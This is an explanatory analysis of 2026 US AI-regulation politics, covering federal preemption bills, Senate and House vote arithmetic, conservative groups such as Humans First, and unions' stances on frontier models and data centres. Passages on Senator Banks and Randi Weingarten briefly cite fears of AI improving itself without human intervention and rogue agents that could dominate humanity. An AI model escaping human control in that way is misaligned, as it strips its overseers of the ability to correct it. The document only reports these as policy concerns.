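On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" to replace state AI rules. On July 1, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a proposed policy statement that some state AI laws are already invalid. The statement relies on implied preemption, the principle that a state law gives way when it conflicts with federal law, even if Congress never explicitly overrode it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that the commission has no authority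 to preempt the states. The statement was still a proposal at the end of November.

A House draft in June was a more serious attempt at the trade Leicht had recommended, federal safety rules in exchange for preemption. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed freezing state laws on AI development for three years and requiring audits of leading developers twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) says House Democrats rejected the 269-page draft within hours, and lists unions and consumer advocates among the critics. A safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Two weeks later, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia,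 wrote to oppose the freeze. Much of the 2025 alliance had come back, although preemption now came with rules that AI safety advocates had asked for.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It covers only developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, a threshold meant to capture the largest systems. States could not impose new duties on these developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, and apply their general laws. These exceptions addressed several objections to the 2025 moratorium, but the bill would preempt the kind of frontier-model law that Fiefia had proposed.

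After the midterms gave Democrats both chambers of Congress, Trahan outlined a different approach on November 19. Under "floor preemption", federal law sets a minimum and states may go further. For example, federal law might require incident reports within 15 days, while one state requires them within 5 and another allows 30. A federal ceiling would replace both state deadlines, while a floor would replace only the 30-day one. Somebody would have to decide which law was "more protective" in less obvious cases, such as when a state law has a shorter deadline but covers fewer kinds of incident.

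A federal floor would suit most of the groups that fought the moratorium, because none would have to give up a stronger state law. It would also remove much of the industry's reason to support the bill. Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, said the aim was "a harmonized national approach" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A floor would not provide that if states kept adding to it. His association claims that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions.

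Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's revision by December 1, and that she might go ahead without him. The revision would also expand incident reporting and require audits of developers whose AI systems help build new models. These changes would give AI safety advocates a stronger bill, but it could lose its Republican co-author.

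### The votes needed from January 2027

Forty-one senators can block most bills even if they don't vote, because ending debate requires 60 votes in favour. If the president vetoes a bill, two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber can override the veto, which takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate when everyone votes.

In the Congress that begins in January, Democrats will have 56 senators and Republicans 44. As of December 1, Lau and colleagues counted at least 259 Democrats and 173 Republicans in the House, with three seats undecided. The table shows how many votes a bill would need from the other party if each party were united, every member voted and Republicans won the three undecided seats.

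| Aim | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a Democratic bill that Trump signs | No Republicans | 4 Republicans |
| Pass a Democratic bill over Trump's veto | 31 Republicans | 11 Republicans |
| Pass a Republican preemption bill that Trump signs | 42 Democrats | 16 Democrats |

Preemption without safety rules is therefore very unlikely to pass before 2029, and Democratic leaders could refuse to schedule a vote on it. Republicans can also block a Democratic bill, even if three of their senators defect. Stopping preemption in Congress no longer requires a cross-party coalition, but passing rules on frontier models still does.

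Democrats could change the 60-vote rule with a simple majority. Greene (2026), in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*, describes the party as divided over this, and Chuck Schumer, its Senate leader, avoided the question on December 1. For a bill on AI rules, the change would remove the need for four Republican senators, but Democrats would still need 11 to override a Trump veto. The change would therefore decide the outcome only for a bill that Trump would sign and that fewer than four Republican senators supported.

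Reconciliation would not avoid the problem either. Democrats could pass a budget bill with 51 votes, but Trump could veto it, and a duty to test AI models would be hard to justify under the Byrd Rule. Cruz got his moratorium past the parliamentarian only by attaching it to grants. Democrats could likewise offer money to companies or states that accepted testing, but a developer could decline the money and skip the tests.

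Finding four Republicans may be harder than the vote on the moratorium suggests. Collins lost her seat in November. Paul generally opposes federal regulation, so his defence of state powers is little evidence that he would support a new federal rule. *Why I'm Nervous as Hell*, an opinion essay in The New Republic, predicts that Democrats will rarely find a fourth Republican, because the senator who supplies the 60th vote will face a well-funded primary challenge, and that they may need a fifth because they cannot rely on John Fetterman. The essay's examples are health subsidies and the minimum wage, on which the parties have fought for years. AI rules may be easier to pass, since most Republican voters say the government has done too little, but no Senate vote has yet tested whether those opinions lead senators to vote for a binding law.

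A bill that Trump signs needs seven fewer Republican senators and about 30 fewer Republican representatives than one passed over his veto, as the first two rows of the table show. He told The New York Times after the midterms that he had "total veto power, so they have to come to us", according to Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026), though he added that he was open to good ideas. His administration has asked for a national standard that replaces state laws. A bill that sets a ceiling, which state laws could not exceed, might win his signature but lose the unions, state legislators and child-safety groups that opposed the moratorium. A bill that sets a floor, which states could build on, might keep most of those groups but give Trump little that he wants.

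Democrats cannot cancel the executive order by statute without his signature either, unless they reach two-thirds in both chambers.

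## Conservative organisations that call for AI rules

Rules for frontier models will probably need Republican votes in the Senate, and a Republican who fears a primary challenge is more likely to listen to pastors and Trump campaign veterans than to AI researchers. Several conservative organisations now campaign for AI rules, though most began with concerns other than dangerous frontier models. Critics on the right accuse the most prominent, Humans First, of being a front for AI safety donors.

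### Reasons for wanting rules

The largest organisations came to AI through campaigns to protect children online. The Heritage Foundation, the Family Policy Alliance, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, the American Principles Project and the Institute for Family Studies are on the policy council of a new group, the Alliance for a Better Future, which wants AI companies to be liable when their products harm children. The group's *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026) quotes Brandon Guffey, a South Carolina Republican who lost his son to online sexual blackmail. He says politicians had more than 20 years to protect children from social media and failed. A liability law would apply to the companies that build frontier models, but it would not require them to test whether a model can help someone design a weapon.

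Religious conservatives also object to AI on grounds of human dignity. In 2025 evangelical leaders wrote to Trump, calling him "the world's leader now by Divine Providence to also guide AI". But they wanted a different approach from his, according to Time's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*. Joe Allen, a former editor on Bannon's *War Room* programme, opposes transhumanism, the belief that technology can free people from human limits. In Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, he says transhumanism should worry Christians because it places human invention above God's creation.

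Such convictions may well outlast a change in Trump's position, but they do not imply a particular law. A commentary in The Washington Stand, a Christian conservative news site, expresses fear of AI controlled by the state as well as by Silicon Valley's "robber barons". Christians who share that fear may hesitate to let a government agency decide which models the public can use.

The main theme of the MAGA populists is distrust of large technology companies. Amy Kremer, who chairs Humans First, says the billionaires who want to do as they like with AI are the same ones who removed Trump from social media and silenced people with doubts about COVID policy. But conservatives can share her distrust and still oppose strict rules. The America First Policy Institute's *America First AI Agenda* puts the American people ahead of Big Tech when their interests conflict, but warns that onerous regulation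 would strangle the AI industry, much as environmentalists held back nuclear power in the 1970s.

Conservatives disagree about whose jobs are at risk. Bannon warns of devastation, while the activist Charlie Kirk wrote in 2025 that AI would probably spare manual workers and that white-collar workers, who increasingly vote Democratic, would lose their jobs first (Axios, *MAGA's AI juggling act*, 2025). Office jobs are more exposed to AI, as Kirk suggested, but his argument is a poor one for recruiting working-class Republicans because it implies that AI mostly threatens other people.

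Conservatives and AI safety advocates are closest on national security. Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska wants to limit foreign adversaries' access to AI chips. In June 2026 Senator Jim Banks of Indiana asked the administration to consider the risk that AI could learn to improve itself without human intervention, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026). Many AI safety advocates regard self-improving AI as one of the most likely ways for people to lose control of the technology. However, Banks asked agencies to consider the risk in voluntary testing and did not call for a legal requirement.

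### The Humans First letter

In mid-May 2026 more than 60 Trump allies signed an open letter that Humans First organised. They asked the president for an executive order requiring the government to test and approve the most powerful AI models before companies release them. Axios first reported the letter on May 18 (*Scoop*, 2026). Bannon told Axios, "we must have mandatory testing and government approval."

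The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* names seven of the signatories. Besides Kremer and Bannon, they include Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies and Ryan Girdusky of the 1776 Project PAC, a right-wing political committee. The other three have ties to AI safety:

- Jason Van Beek works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause in training.
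- Brendan Steinhauser leads the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that began advertising in June 2025 with separate messages for the left and the right. He is also a former Tea Party organiser.
- Geoffrey Miller, the psychologist who confronted Palantir's technology chief at the National Conservatism Conference, has long been active among effective altruists.

WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems* reports that around three dozen signatories were church leaders. They made up roughly half of the list, while people from AI safety organisations were a small minority.

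The signatories warned that powerful AI could threaten critical infrastructure, the financial system, elections, biosecurity and the armed forces. They argued that no company should decide alone whether to release such a system, and said that some companies had openly discussed selling their best models to countries with different values. They pointed out that the government strictly controls nuclear material and certifies aircraft, and argued that it should take equal care with AI that could help someone design a bioweapon or break into a power grid. They also praised Trump's leadership and blamed "unelected elites" in the industry, so a Republican could endorse the demand without criticising the president.

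Most Republican state legislators would not have accepted a demand for government approval of frontier models in 2021. Approval would also be harder to apply to these models than to aircraft. An aviation regulator can refuse a certificate because there are agreed standards for a safe aircraft. Frontier models have no comparable standards, so a law requiring approval would have to specify who writes them.

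The White House was already considering an order on AI testing when the letter arrived. *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give the government early access to their models. But Axios reported that even officials who supported testing had backed away from government approval. Within days of the letter, Trump called off the signing of a planned order. Fortune (2026) reported in May that technology billionaires had persuaded him to do so.

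On June 2 Trump signed an order that expanded voluntary testing, according to Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026). Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* reports that Kremer claimed this pared-back version as a win. The order supported the idea that the government should examine frontier models, but it left out the legal duty and the power of approval. There is little evidence that the letter caused Trump to sign it.

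### Who built and funds Humans First

Humans First grew out of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy organisation. Allen says he began discussing the idea with CAIS's leaders in summer 2025. In January 2026 Oliver Zhang, the managing director of CAIS, and a colleague incorporated what became Humans First. CAIS also gave it a start-up loan, an organiser told NBC News (*MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*). Kremer told Transformer in the summer that Humans First had not yet repaid the loan, but would not say how much it was. Humans First did not answer when Transformer asked whether it had other funders.

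Humans First launched in March as a nonpartisan movement. Kremer led its conservative wing and Alexander McCoy, a progressive organiser, led its liberal one. About 75 people, from MAGA conservatives to environmentalists, attended a meeting in a Manhattan church that month. In April the group became a purely conservative organisation under Kremer, and the liberal wing began to form a separate group. Allen, who had wanted a movement outside the parties, left. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that the original plan was "a great idea" in theory but that left and right work in completely different ways (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026).

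Criticism from the right probably hastened the split. In The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel called Humans First "astroturf", meaning a campaign with faked popular support. He argued that effective altruists had built it to promote their regulations, which he regards as censorship, to conservatives who would not trust them directly. David Sacks shared the article on X, and Elon Musk called it troubling. The Bull Moose Project, an "America First" advocacy group, alleged that the effective altruism movement as a whole hires Republican lobbyists for cover while its staff, donors and policies remain overwhelmingly Democratic.

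Schachtel is right about where Humans First came from. CAIS staff set it up, and when CAIS wanted someone to lead the conservative wing, Steinhauser recommended Kremer. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave CAIS more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz's link to Humans First is indirect, since the known payment to the group is a loan from CAIS, and no published record shows a grant from him or his foundation.

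Kremer answers that she does not know Moskovitz, that Humans First has taken no money from him, and that he had not given to CAIS for several years. She also says Humans First was already separate from CAIS when she joined. This claim is hard to reconcile with Steinhauser's account of her recruitment, although the group may have been legally independent by then. CAIS denied that effective altruism was behind the project and wrote that "the less influence [effective altruism] has on AI safety, the better". Allen said nobody had recruited him as a stooge, since he had campaigned on the subject for years.

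The claim that the support is fake is much weaker. Schachtel concedes that Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck may be sincere, and complains that the organisers "harvested" views that already existed. Organising people who already hold a view is ordinary politics. His charge of censorship also fits the May letter poorly. The signatories mentioned disinformation, but they demanded that the government test systems that could help people build weapons or attack infrastructure.

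The evidence is mixed on whether Humans First has members who follow its lead. It planned protests against data centres in at least 13 places for July 18. Transformer reported that more than 30 people at a New Jersey protest were angry about a local project, but none of those it interviewed knew much about Humans First beyond its name. The protesters included both Democrats and Republicans. In *Fake MAGA?*, Berrien objected that the group was using a left-wing network to set up its protests. Humans First's spokesman, Chris Barron, replied to complaints about liberals at the rallies that MAGA had itself grown by converting people. The protests show real opposition to data centres, but they do not show that Humans First has a conservative membership that wants frontier models tested.

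Both sides in this argument have financial interests. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. Schachtel is a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, a group backed by Sacks that plans to score members of Congress on their support for Trump's AI agenda, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Both sides agree that CAIS founded Humans First, so that claim is fairly secure. Humans First could address much of the remaining suspicion by publishing the size of the loan and a list of its donors.

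Other safety groups have the same problem. Public First Action, which has received money from Anthropic, announced a $15 million campaign for Republicans who back AI safeguards, including Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody. As a nonprofit, it does not have to name its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* pointed out that Leading the Future, the industry's main super PAC, discloses all of its donors. A primary opponent can easily attack a Republican for accepting help from a group with hidden donors.

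### Alliance for a Better Future

The Alliance for a Better Future launched on March 23, 2026, three days after the White House asked Congress for a national standard on AI. Its chief executive, Janet Kelly, was health secretary under Virginia's Republican governor Glenn Youngkin, and its chairman, Tim Estes, runs an AI company. The group planned to spend at least $10 million in 2026 on lobbying and advertising. It named no donors in its launch announcement.

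Sources disagree about the group's stance toward the AI industry. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* presented it as an opponent of the industry, while Gage calls it a pro-AI group allied with the tech right. The group's own statements support Axios' description. At the launch, Kelly accused technology companies of seeking "regulatory and legal amnesty" and of trying to eliminate state protections, which is the argument against preemption. The issues in the group's lobbying filing are also not typical causes of the tech right. They are children's online safety, privacy and intellectual property, according to congress.wiki's *Alliance for a Better Future*.

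Its election spending explains some of the confusion. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, reports that the group spent just over $1 million on Mike Rogers in Michigan, $810,000 on Susan Collins in Maine and $171,000 on Ashley Hinson in Iowa. All three were Republican Senate candidates, and all lost. In Kansas the group bought an advertisement for Senator Roger Marshall, who also lost. The advertisement promoted AI and warned that politicians such as Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit".

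The Kansas advertisement fits Gage's label, but the money for Collins does not, since she had sponsored the amendment that removed the moratorium on state AI laws. The group is best described as a Republican organisation that wants AI to advance under rules that protect families. It could be a strong ally on child safety and in opposing preemption. However, it is unlikely to put AI safety ahead of its party, because it attacked Sanders for wanting to regulate AI while campaigning for AI rules itself.

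The group's polling should also be read with caution. The group reported that, by 77 to 13 percent, voters preferred a candidate who wanted safeguards over one who said the United States could not restrict AI because China would get ahead. The second candidate rejected any restriction, a more extreme position than most Republicans who oppose new rules hold.

### Trump, the tech right and China

Opponents of these groups mainly cite competition with China. Sacks has warned that regulation would threaten America's position in the race to build human-level AI, and the prevailing view in the White House is that the country will win by keeping rules light and removing most state AI laws. House Speaker Mike Johnson defended the 2025 moratorium by saying that 50 sets of state rules would endanger national security. Trump applies the same thinking to data centres. TechRadar's *SuperPACs are funneling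 millions of dollars into pro-AI candidates* reports that he said communities that reject them will end up "backwards and poor".

Estes answers that America cannot beat China "by copying China's values", and that its AI must be trustworthy to win the race. The signatories of the May letter used national security to argue for rules, since a model that can break into a power grid is dangerous whoever built it. Competition with China is a serious objection to halting development, but a weaker one to a test that takes a few weeks, because the test would slow American companies less. Trump has also not treated competition as a reason to avoid all cooperation. After meeting Xi Jinping in May, he said they had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails".

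The administration has also been less hands-off in practice than its statements suggest. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the administration had restricted frontier models that summer and released them selectively, with few published rules. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials assessed its capabilities. The government was already holding back models, much as the May signatories wanted, but without a law setting out what companies had to prove.

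In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the voluntary framework behind his June order. Later that month, several AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. These arrangements let Trump respond to worried supporters without giving a regulator lasting power over the industry. They also leave companies free to withdraw and give the next president nothing to enforce.

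### Republican bills and governors

Some Republican senators have proposed binding rules. The table covers the main bills by Hawley and Marsha Blackburn.

| Bill | Sponsor | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Kids Online Safety Act | Blackburn | Make online platforms take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors |
| TRUMP America AI Act | Blackburn | Write the president's call for a national AI framework into law |
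| GUARD Act | Hawley | Ban AI companion chatbots for minors |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Hawley | Make large employers report layoffs caused by AI |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley | Bar the release of advanced models whose developers refuse to take part in federal testing |

Hawley's testing bill comes closest to the demand in the May letter. He introduced it in 2025 with Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and also found Democratic partners for his bills on chatbots and layoffs. Each bill addresses a different conservative concern, but only the testing bill deals with dangerous capabilities before release.

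Blackburn is a less certain ally on frontier models. Her national framework builds on an executive order that targets state AI laws, even though she helped save those laws in 2025. Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) reports that Public First Action nevertheless advertised in support of both her bills. AI safety advocates who want strong federal rules may accept some preemption of state laws in return, but conservatives who opposed it to defend state powers have less reason to do so.

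Republican governors have more freedom to defy the White House because their own states' laws are at stake. Ron DeSantis of Florida, one of the most prominent Republican critics of rapid AI development, proposed an AI Bill of Rights for his state. Humans First sent Kremer and Allen to Tallahassee to campaign for it, according to Spitfire News. The bill passed the state Senate but then stalled, although Republicans held large majorities in both chambers.

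## Labour unions and AI safety advocates

Unions have millions of members, whereas conservative groups such as Humans First have yet to show that they have a large following. The AFL-CIO alone, a federation of 65 unions, represents nearly 15 million workers, and worries about AI dominated much of its convention in June 2026, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026). But unions mostly want a say in how employers use AI, while AI safety advocates want to influence what developers build. These aims overlap in places, and came closest in December 2026, when the president of a large teachers' union called for a pause on dangerous frontier models.

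### What unions ask for

In October 2025, the AFL-CIO published eight principles in *Artificial Intelligence: Principles to Protect Workers* (2025). It wants employers to negotiate with unions over new technology, give notice before AI reduces jobs, and tell workers what data they collect and get their consent. It also wants a person to review automated decisions about hiring, pay, discipline and firing, and workers to be able to appeal them. It says developers should have to get explicit consent and pay before training models on creative work. At the 2026 convention, the AFL-CIO's *Resolution 7* (2026) turned these principles into a campaign for new laws in every state.

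Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026) reports on the federation's survey of more than 1,200 workers. In the survey, 94 percent said employers should tell workers when AI monitors them, while 7 percent said their employer had disclosed such monitoring. Few people would oppose disclosure when asked, so the 94 percent figure is weak evidence of how much workers care about it.

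Some union contracts already limit how employers can introduce AI and automation. Las Vegas hospitality workers won an agreement that requires Caesars Entertainment to give six months' notice before introducing AI or robotics and to offer affected workers retraining and severance, according to Bloomberg Law. The Teamsters, whose members include truck drivers, have a freight contract through 2028 that bars ABF Freight from using autonomous vehicles without a union driver. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, objects that ABF is giving up an estimated 42 percent cut in operating costs per mile.

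SAG-AFTRA, the union of film and television performers, is most concerned with digital replicas, which are computer-generated copies of a real person's voice or appearance. Its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, says every contract it has negotiated has AI protections. These include consent and fair pay for replicas, and notice and bargaining over synthetic performers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails*.

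The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) has the broadest list of demands. In *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, adopted in July 2026, it calls for a right to refuse untested AI at work, a "tech tax" on large companies and a ban on companion chatbots for children under 16. Religious conservatives could support the chatbot ban, which is milder than Senator Hawley's chatbot bill.

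AI safety advocates could support other union demands. The AFL-CIO wants AI systems tested before and during use, protection for whistleblowers, and large penalties for companies whose systems harm workers or the public. Safety advocates want the same measures for frontier models, but to address different dangers. A joint bill would have to require tests for both sets of dangers, and the unions would need a reason to keep fighting for tests of dangerous capabilities if employers agreed to the other demands.

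### Catastrophic risk and calls for a pause

In its resolution, the AFL-CIO accuses technology billionaires of releasing "untested and potentially dangerous technologies". The dangers it describes are lost jobs, surveillance, discrimination, unsafe work and damage to democracy. It doesn't mention extinction or loss of control over AI, and it doesn't call for a pause in development. It also says the technology is often "fundamentally flawed", a view closer to that of left-wing sceptics than to that of people who fear superintelligence.

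The American Federation of Teachers has moved further towards the safety advocates. Its 2023 resolution *Social Media, Artificial Intelligence and Generative Artificial Intelligence* quoted a statement by AI scientists and company heads that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But none of its demands addressed that risk, and the union's 2026 resolution did not call for a pause.

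The union's president, Randi Weingarten, has since gone beyond both resolutions. She appeared on a panel at the Pro-Human Assembly on September 15, and five days later the union published her column *AI safety must be the priority* (2026). According to VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*, she said warnings of rogue AI agents that could "dominate and even extinguish humanity" were no longer science fiction.

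On December 1, in *We Must Keep Humans in Control* (2026), Weingarten called for an immediate pause on developing and deploying frontier systems that pose "potentially catastrophic or existential risks". The pause would last until enforceable, independently verified safeguards were in place. She also wanted to prohibit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system modifies itself to become more capable. The next day Senator Bernie Sanders asked the Senate to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, as Mint's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI A National Emergency On U.S. Senate Floor* (2026) reports.

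These are central demands of the more radical AI safety organisations, and the head of a union with 1.8 million members now makes them too. But Weingarten spoke for herself, and less than five months earlier delegates had adopted a long AI policy that did not call for a pause. She also did not say who would decide which systems were dangerous enough to stop.

Her reasons go beyond those of most safety advocates. She fears that AI companies have borrowed so much that a crash could damage her members' pensions, and the AFT has asked the Treasury secretary to investigate. But this concern could make a pause harder to support, because a sudden halt might cause the fall in share prices that she wants to prevent.

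### SAG-AFTRA and SB 1047

The best-known case of union support for a frontier-model bill is SAG-AFTRA's 2024 endorsement of California's SB 1047. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that the Center for AI Safety, Elon Musk and more than 100 current and former employees of AI-related companies also backed the bill, while Nancy Pelosi and other Democrats in Congress urged Governor Newsom to veto it.

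SAG-AFTRA took no part in the debate until the bill had passed the legislature, then wrote to Newsom on September 9 urging him to sign it. Some of the union's leaders, and the actor Sean Astin, who later became its president, signed a letter from Hollywood figures saying that grave threats from AI "used to be the stuff of science fiction, but not anymore" (Government Technology published extracts). The bill's sponsors also counted the unions of service workers and of food and retail workers among its supporters.

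That month Newsom went to the union's headquarters to sign two bills it had supported. According to SAG-AFTRA, one requires a performer's informed consent before anyone uses their digital replica, and the other protects the voices and likenesses of performers who have died. He vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Praises Governor Newsom for Taking Action 'Against AI Abuse'* reported that in October 2025 he signed another law on performers' likenesses.

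SAG-AFTRA won its own bills, but the safety advocates lost SB 1047. The largest AI companies fought that bill hard, so its defeat does not show that the union failed to try. But the union had not helped to write the bill or find votes for it, and it endorsed SB 1047 when its support could influence only the governor.

### Shared signatures and shared work

Signing a statement requires little of an organisation, while in shared work each side spends staff time, money or political favours on something the other wants. The SAG-AFTRA letter was closer to signing a statement than to shared work, as was union support for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, unless the signatories also lobbied for its frontier-model demands. In 2025 unions and safety groups both opposed the moratorium on state AI laws, but that only required them to resist the same provision.

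Unions organise their larger campaigns around their own agenda. In April 2026 the AFL-CIO and 39 other groups told Congress that labour protections must come first in any new federal AI law (Elletson, 2026, *Unions Ask Congress To Enact Worker-Friendly AI Legislation*). A safety group could sign such a letter without getting any rule on frontier models in return.

Appearing together at an event can be even weaker evidence of a shared position. Several union leaders joined Sanders at an event that month, and Futurism's *Unions Attack AI for Menacing Human Jobs* described them as a united opposition renewing his call for a pause. But Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) found that only two of them, from the nurses' and flight attendants' unions, had explicitly supported a slowdown.

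The small Pittsburgh coalition of unions and student groups looks more like a working partnership, because it has recruited organisations to campaign together. Weingarten's call for a pause could lead to a larger partnership if the AFT assigned lobbyists to it or asked its local branches to raise it with members of Congress. The union's commitment will become clearer when a frontier-model bill competes with a school-funding bill for its attention.

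### Building trades and data centres

Construction unions have the clearest reason to resist a slowdown in AI, because the industry has brought them so much work. In *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers* (2026), Marc Levy of the Associated Press reports that data centres account for at least 40 percent of the hours that members of the central Ohio building trades council work, and at least half for an electricians' local around Washington. A boilermakers' local in Pennsylvania that had recruited no apprentices for four years now has a class of more than 200.

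The plumbers' and pipefitters' union says it has members on over 90 percent of American data-centre projects. A contractors' association estimates that about a third of data-centre construction is unionised. Both figures can be right, because one site can employ union pipefitters and many non-union workers.

In return, the unions support the companies politically. They opposed a moratorium on data centres in Maine, energy standards in Illinois and an end to Virginia's tax exemption for the industry. Katie Muth, a Democratic state senator in Pennsylvania, told Levy that she struggles to win Democratic support for her data-centre rules because a weaker, union-backed bill competes with hers. At some packed council meetings, only union representatives speak in favour of a project.

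Mark McManus, who leads the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, argues that companies would build the data centres even if his members refused the work. He is probably right about a boycott by one union, since contractors could hire other workers. But his argument doesn't justify lobbying against a moratorium, because a moratorium would bind every contractor in the state.

Sanders's proposed national moratorium has split the unions. The table gives their positions in spring and summer 2026, mostly from Bloomberg Law.

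| Organisation | Position on a data-centre moratorium |
|---|---|
| North America's Building Trades Unions | Opposed |
| International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers | Opposed; asked members to lobby Congress against it |
| AFL-CIO | Opposed |
| American Federation of Teachers | Did not call for one; deferred to the AFL-CIO |
| Association of Flight Attendants | President wanted a slowdown; no formal endorsement |
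| National Nurses United | Endorsed Sanders's bill |

AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler answered "No" when asked whether she would support a moratorium (Mueller, in *AFL-CIO skeptical of government AI stake*). As a compromise, the federation demands that companies build data centres with union labour and pay their fair share of energy and water costs. The sheet metal and transport workers' union takes a similar position in its account of the convention, noting that its members build data centres but opposing the use of AI for surveillance and exploitation (SMART (2026)). Sara Nelson of the flight attendants' union thought the AFL-CIO resolution did too little about AI itself.

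Public employees have different interests because their employers may have to provide services to new data centers. AFSCME's *Data Centers* (2026), a resolution at the August convention of the largest union of state and local government workers, warned of the pressure on water utilities and town budgets. Residents who oppose a local project may therefore find allies in one union and opponents in another.

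This dispute matters less to safety advocates who want frontier models tested than to those who want development stopped. Testing models before release need not cancel any construction jobs, but a long pause might, since companies would need fewer new data centres if they could not train larger models. The building trades unions also repeat the industry's claim that America is in a security race with China. Advocates who want only testing could reasonably ask these unions to stay neutral, and should keep their bill separate from any fight over data centres.

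### Good contracts and company money

A union's agreement with an AI company can leave a safety advocate's main concern unaddressed. In November 2026 the American Federation of Teachers and its New York City affiliate reached an agreement with Anthropic on AI in schools, two months after a similar one with Microsoft. The Korean news site Pressian explains the 30-page text in *미교사연맹과 앤트로픽의 'AI 교섭'이 한국 노동운동에 던지는 질문*. The agreement prohibits companion chatbots, eye tracking and attempts to infer pupils' emotions. Anthropic must explain in plain language how its product works and fails, and it cannot add features without disclosing them. The unions can seek damages or a court order if Anthropic breaks the terms.

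Pressian points out that the unions bargained over the conditions for using AI and did not contest whether schools should use it. The agreement is impressive, particularly because Anthropic doesn't employ the teachers and had no duty to negotiate, but it does not restrict the training of a more powerful model. Weingarten sees no contradiction in working with companies that accept binding safeguards while seeking a pause on the most dangerous systems. But a union that depends on a company for classroom tools may find it harder to demand that the company stop its most valuable project.

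Funding from AI companies for an AFT project strengthens that doubt. In July 2025 the union founded an academy with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers in AI, according to Education International's *Union-powered National Academy for AI Instruction* (2025). Futurism puts the companies' funding at $23 million. The far-left World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026) cites the funding as evidence that the union has sold out, and also attacks Weingarten for sharing a platform with Steve Bannon.

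The union's conduct does not fit the charge well. *Teachers' Union's AI Plan Seeks 'Big Tech Tax,' Elementary Screen Bans* (Sparks, 2026) reports that the union wanted a "seat at the table" with the companies when it founded the academy, but by May 2026 wanted to keep much student use of AI out of classrooms. The call for a pause came later, and a pause would cost all three funders a great deal. The funding is still a reason to check whether the union lobbies for what its president has called for.

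Unions have similar reasons to be suspicious of safety groups. Anthropic has given money to Public First Action, and Anthropic's early investors include the donor Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. A donor with shares in one developer could profit from rules that burden its rivals, though a real pause in AI development would hurt that investment too. Whatever such donors believe, union negotiators can ask a safety group to disclose its funding and to support a measure that the donors' companies would dislike, such as a duty to bargain over AI.

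### Layoff reports and drivers in autonomous trucks

One labour cause that might attract Republicans is collecting data on jobs lost to AI. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. Under the bill, the Labor Department would collect and publish quarterly figures on layoffs, hiring and retraining linked to AI. Federal action on AI and jobs was stalled in April 2026, Broadband Breakfast reported, and the AFL-CIO was concentrating on contracts and state laws.

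The bill suits a cross-party coalition because it requires only information, and about three-quarters of voters in the Institute for Family Studies survey supported such reports. But it gives unions less than they ask for, because a quarterly report counts workers after they have lost their jobs, while advance notice gives them time to bargain or retrain. The figures would also depend on employers' explanations, and a company might blame AI for cuts it wanted anyway or avoid mentioning AI to escape criticism.

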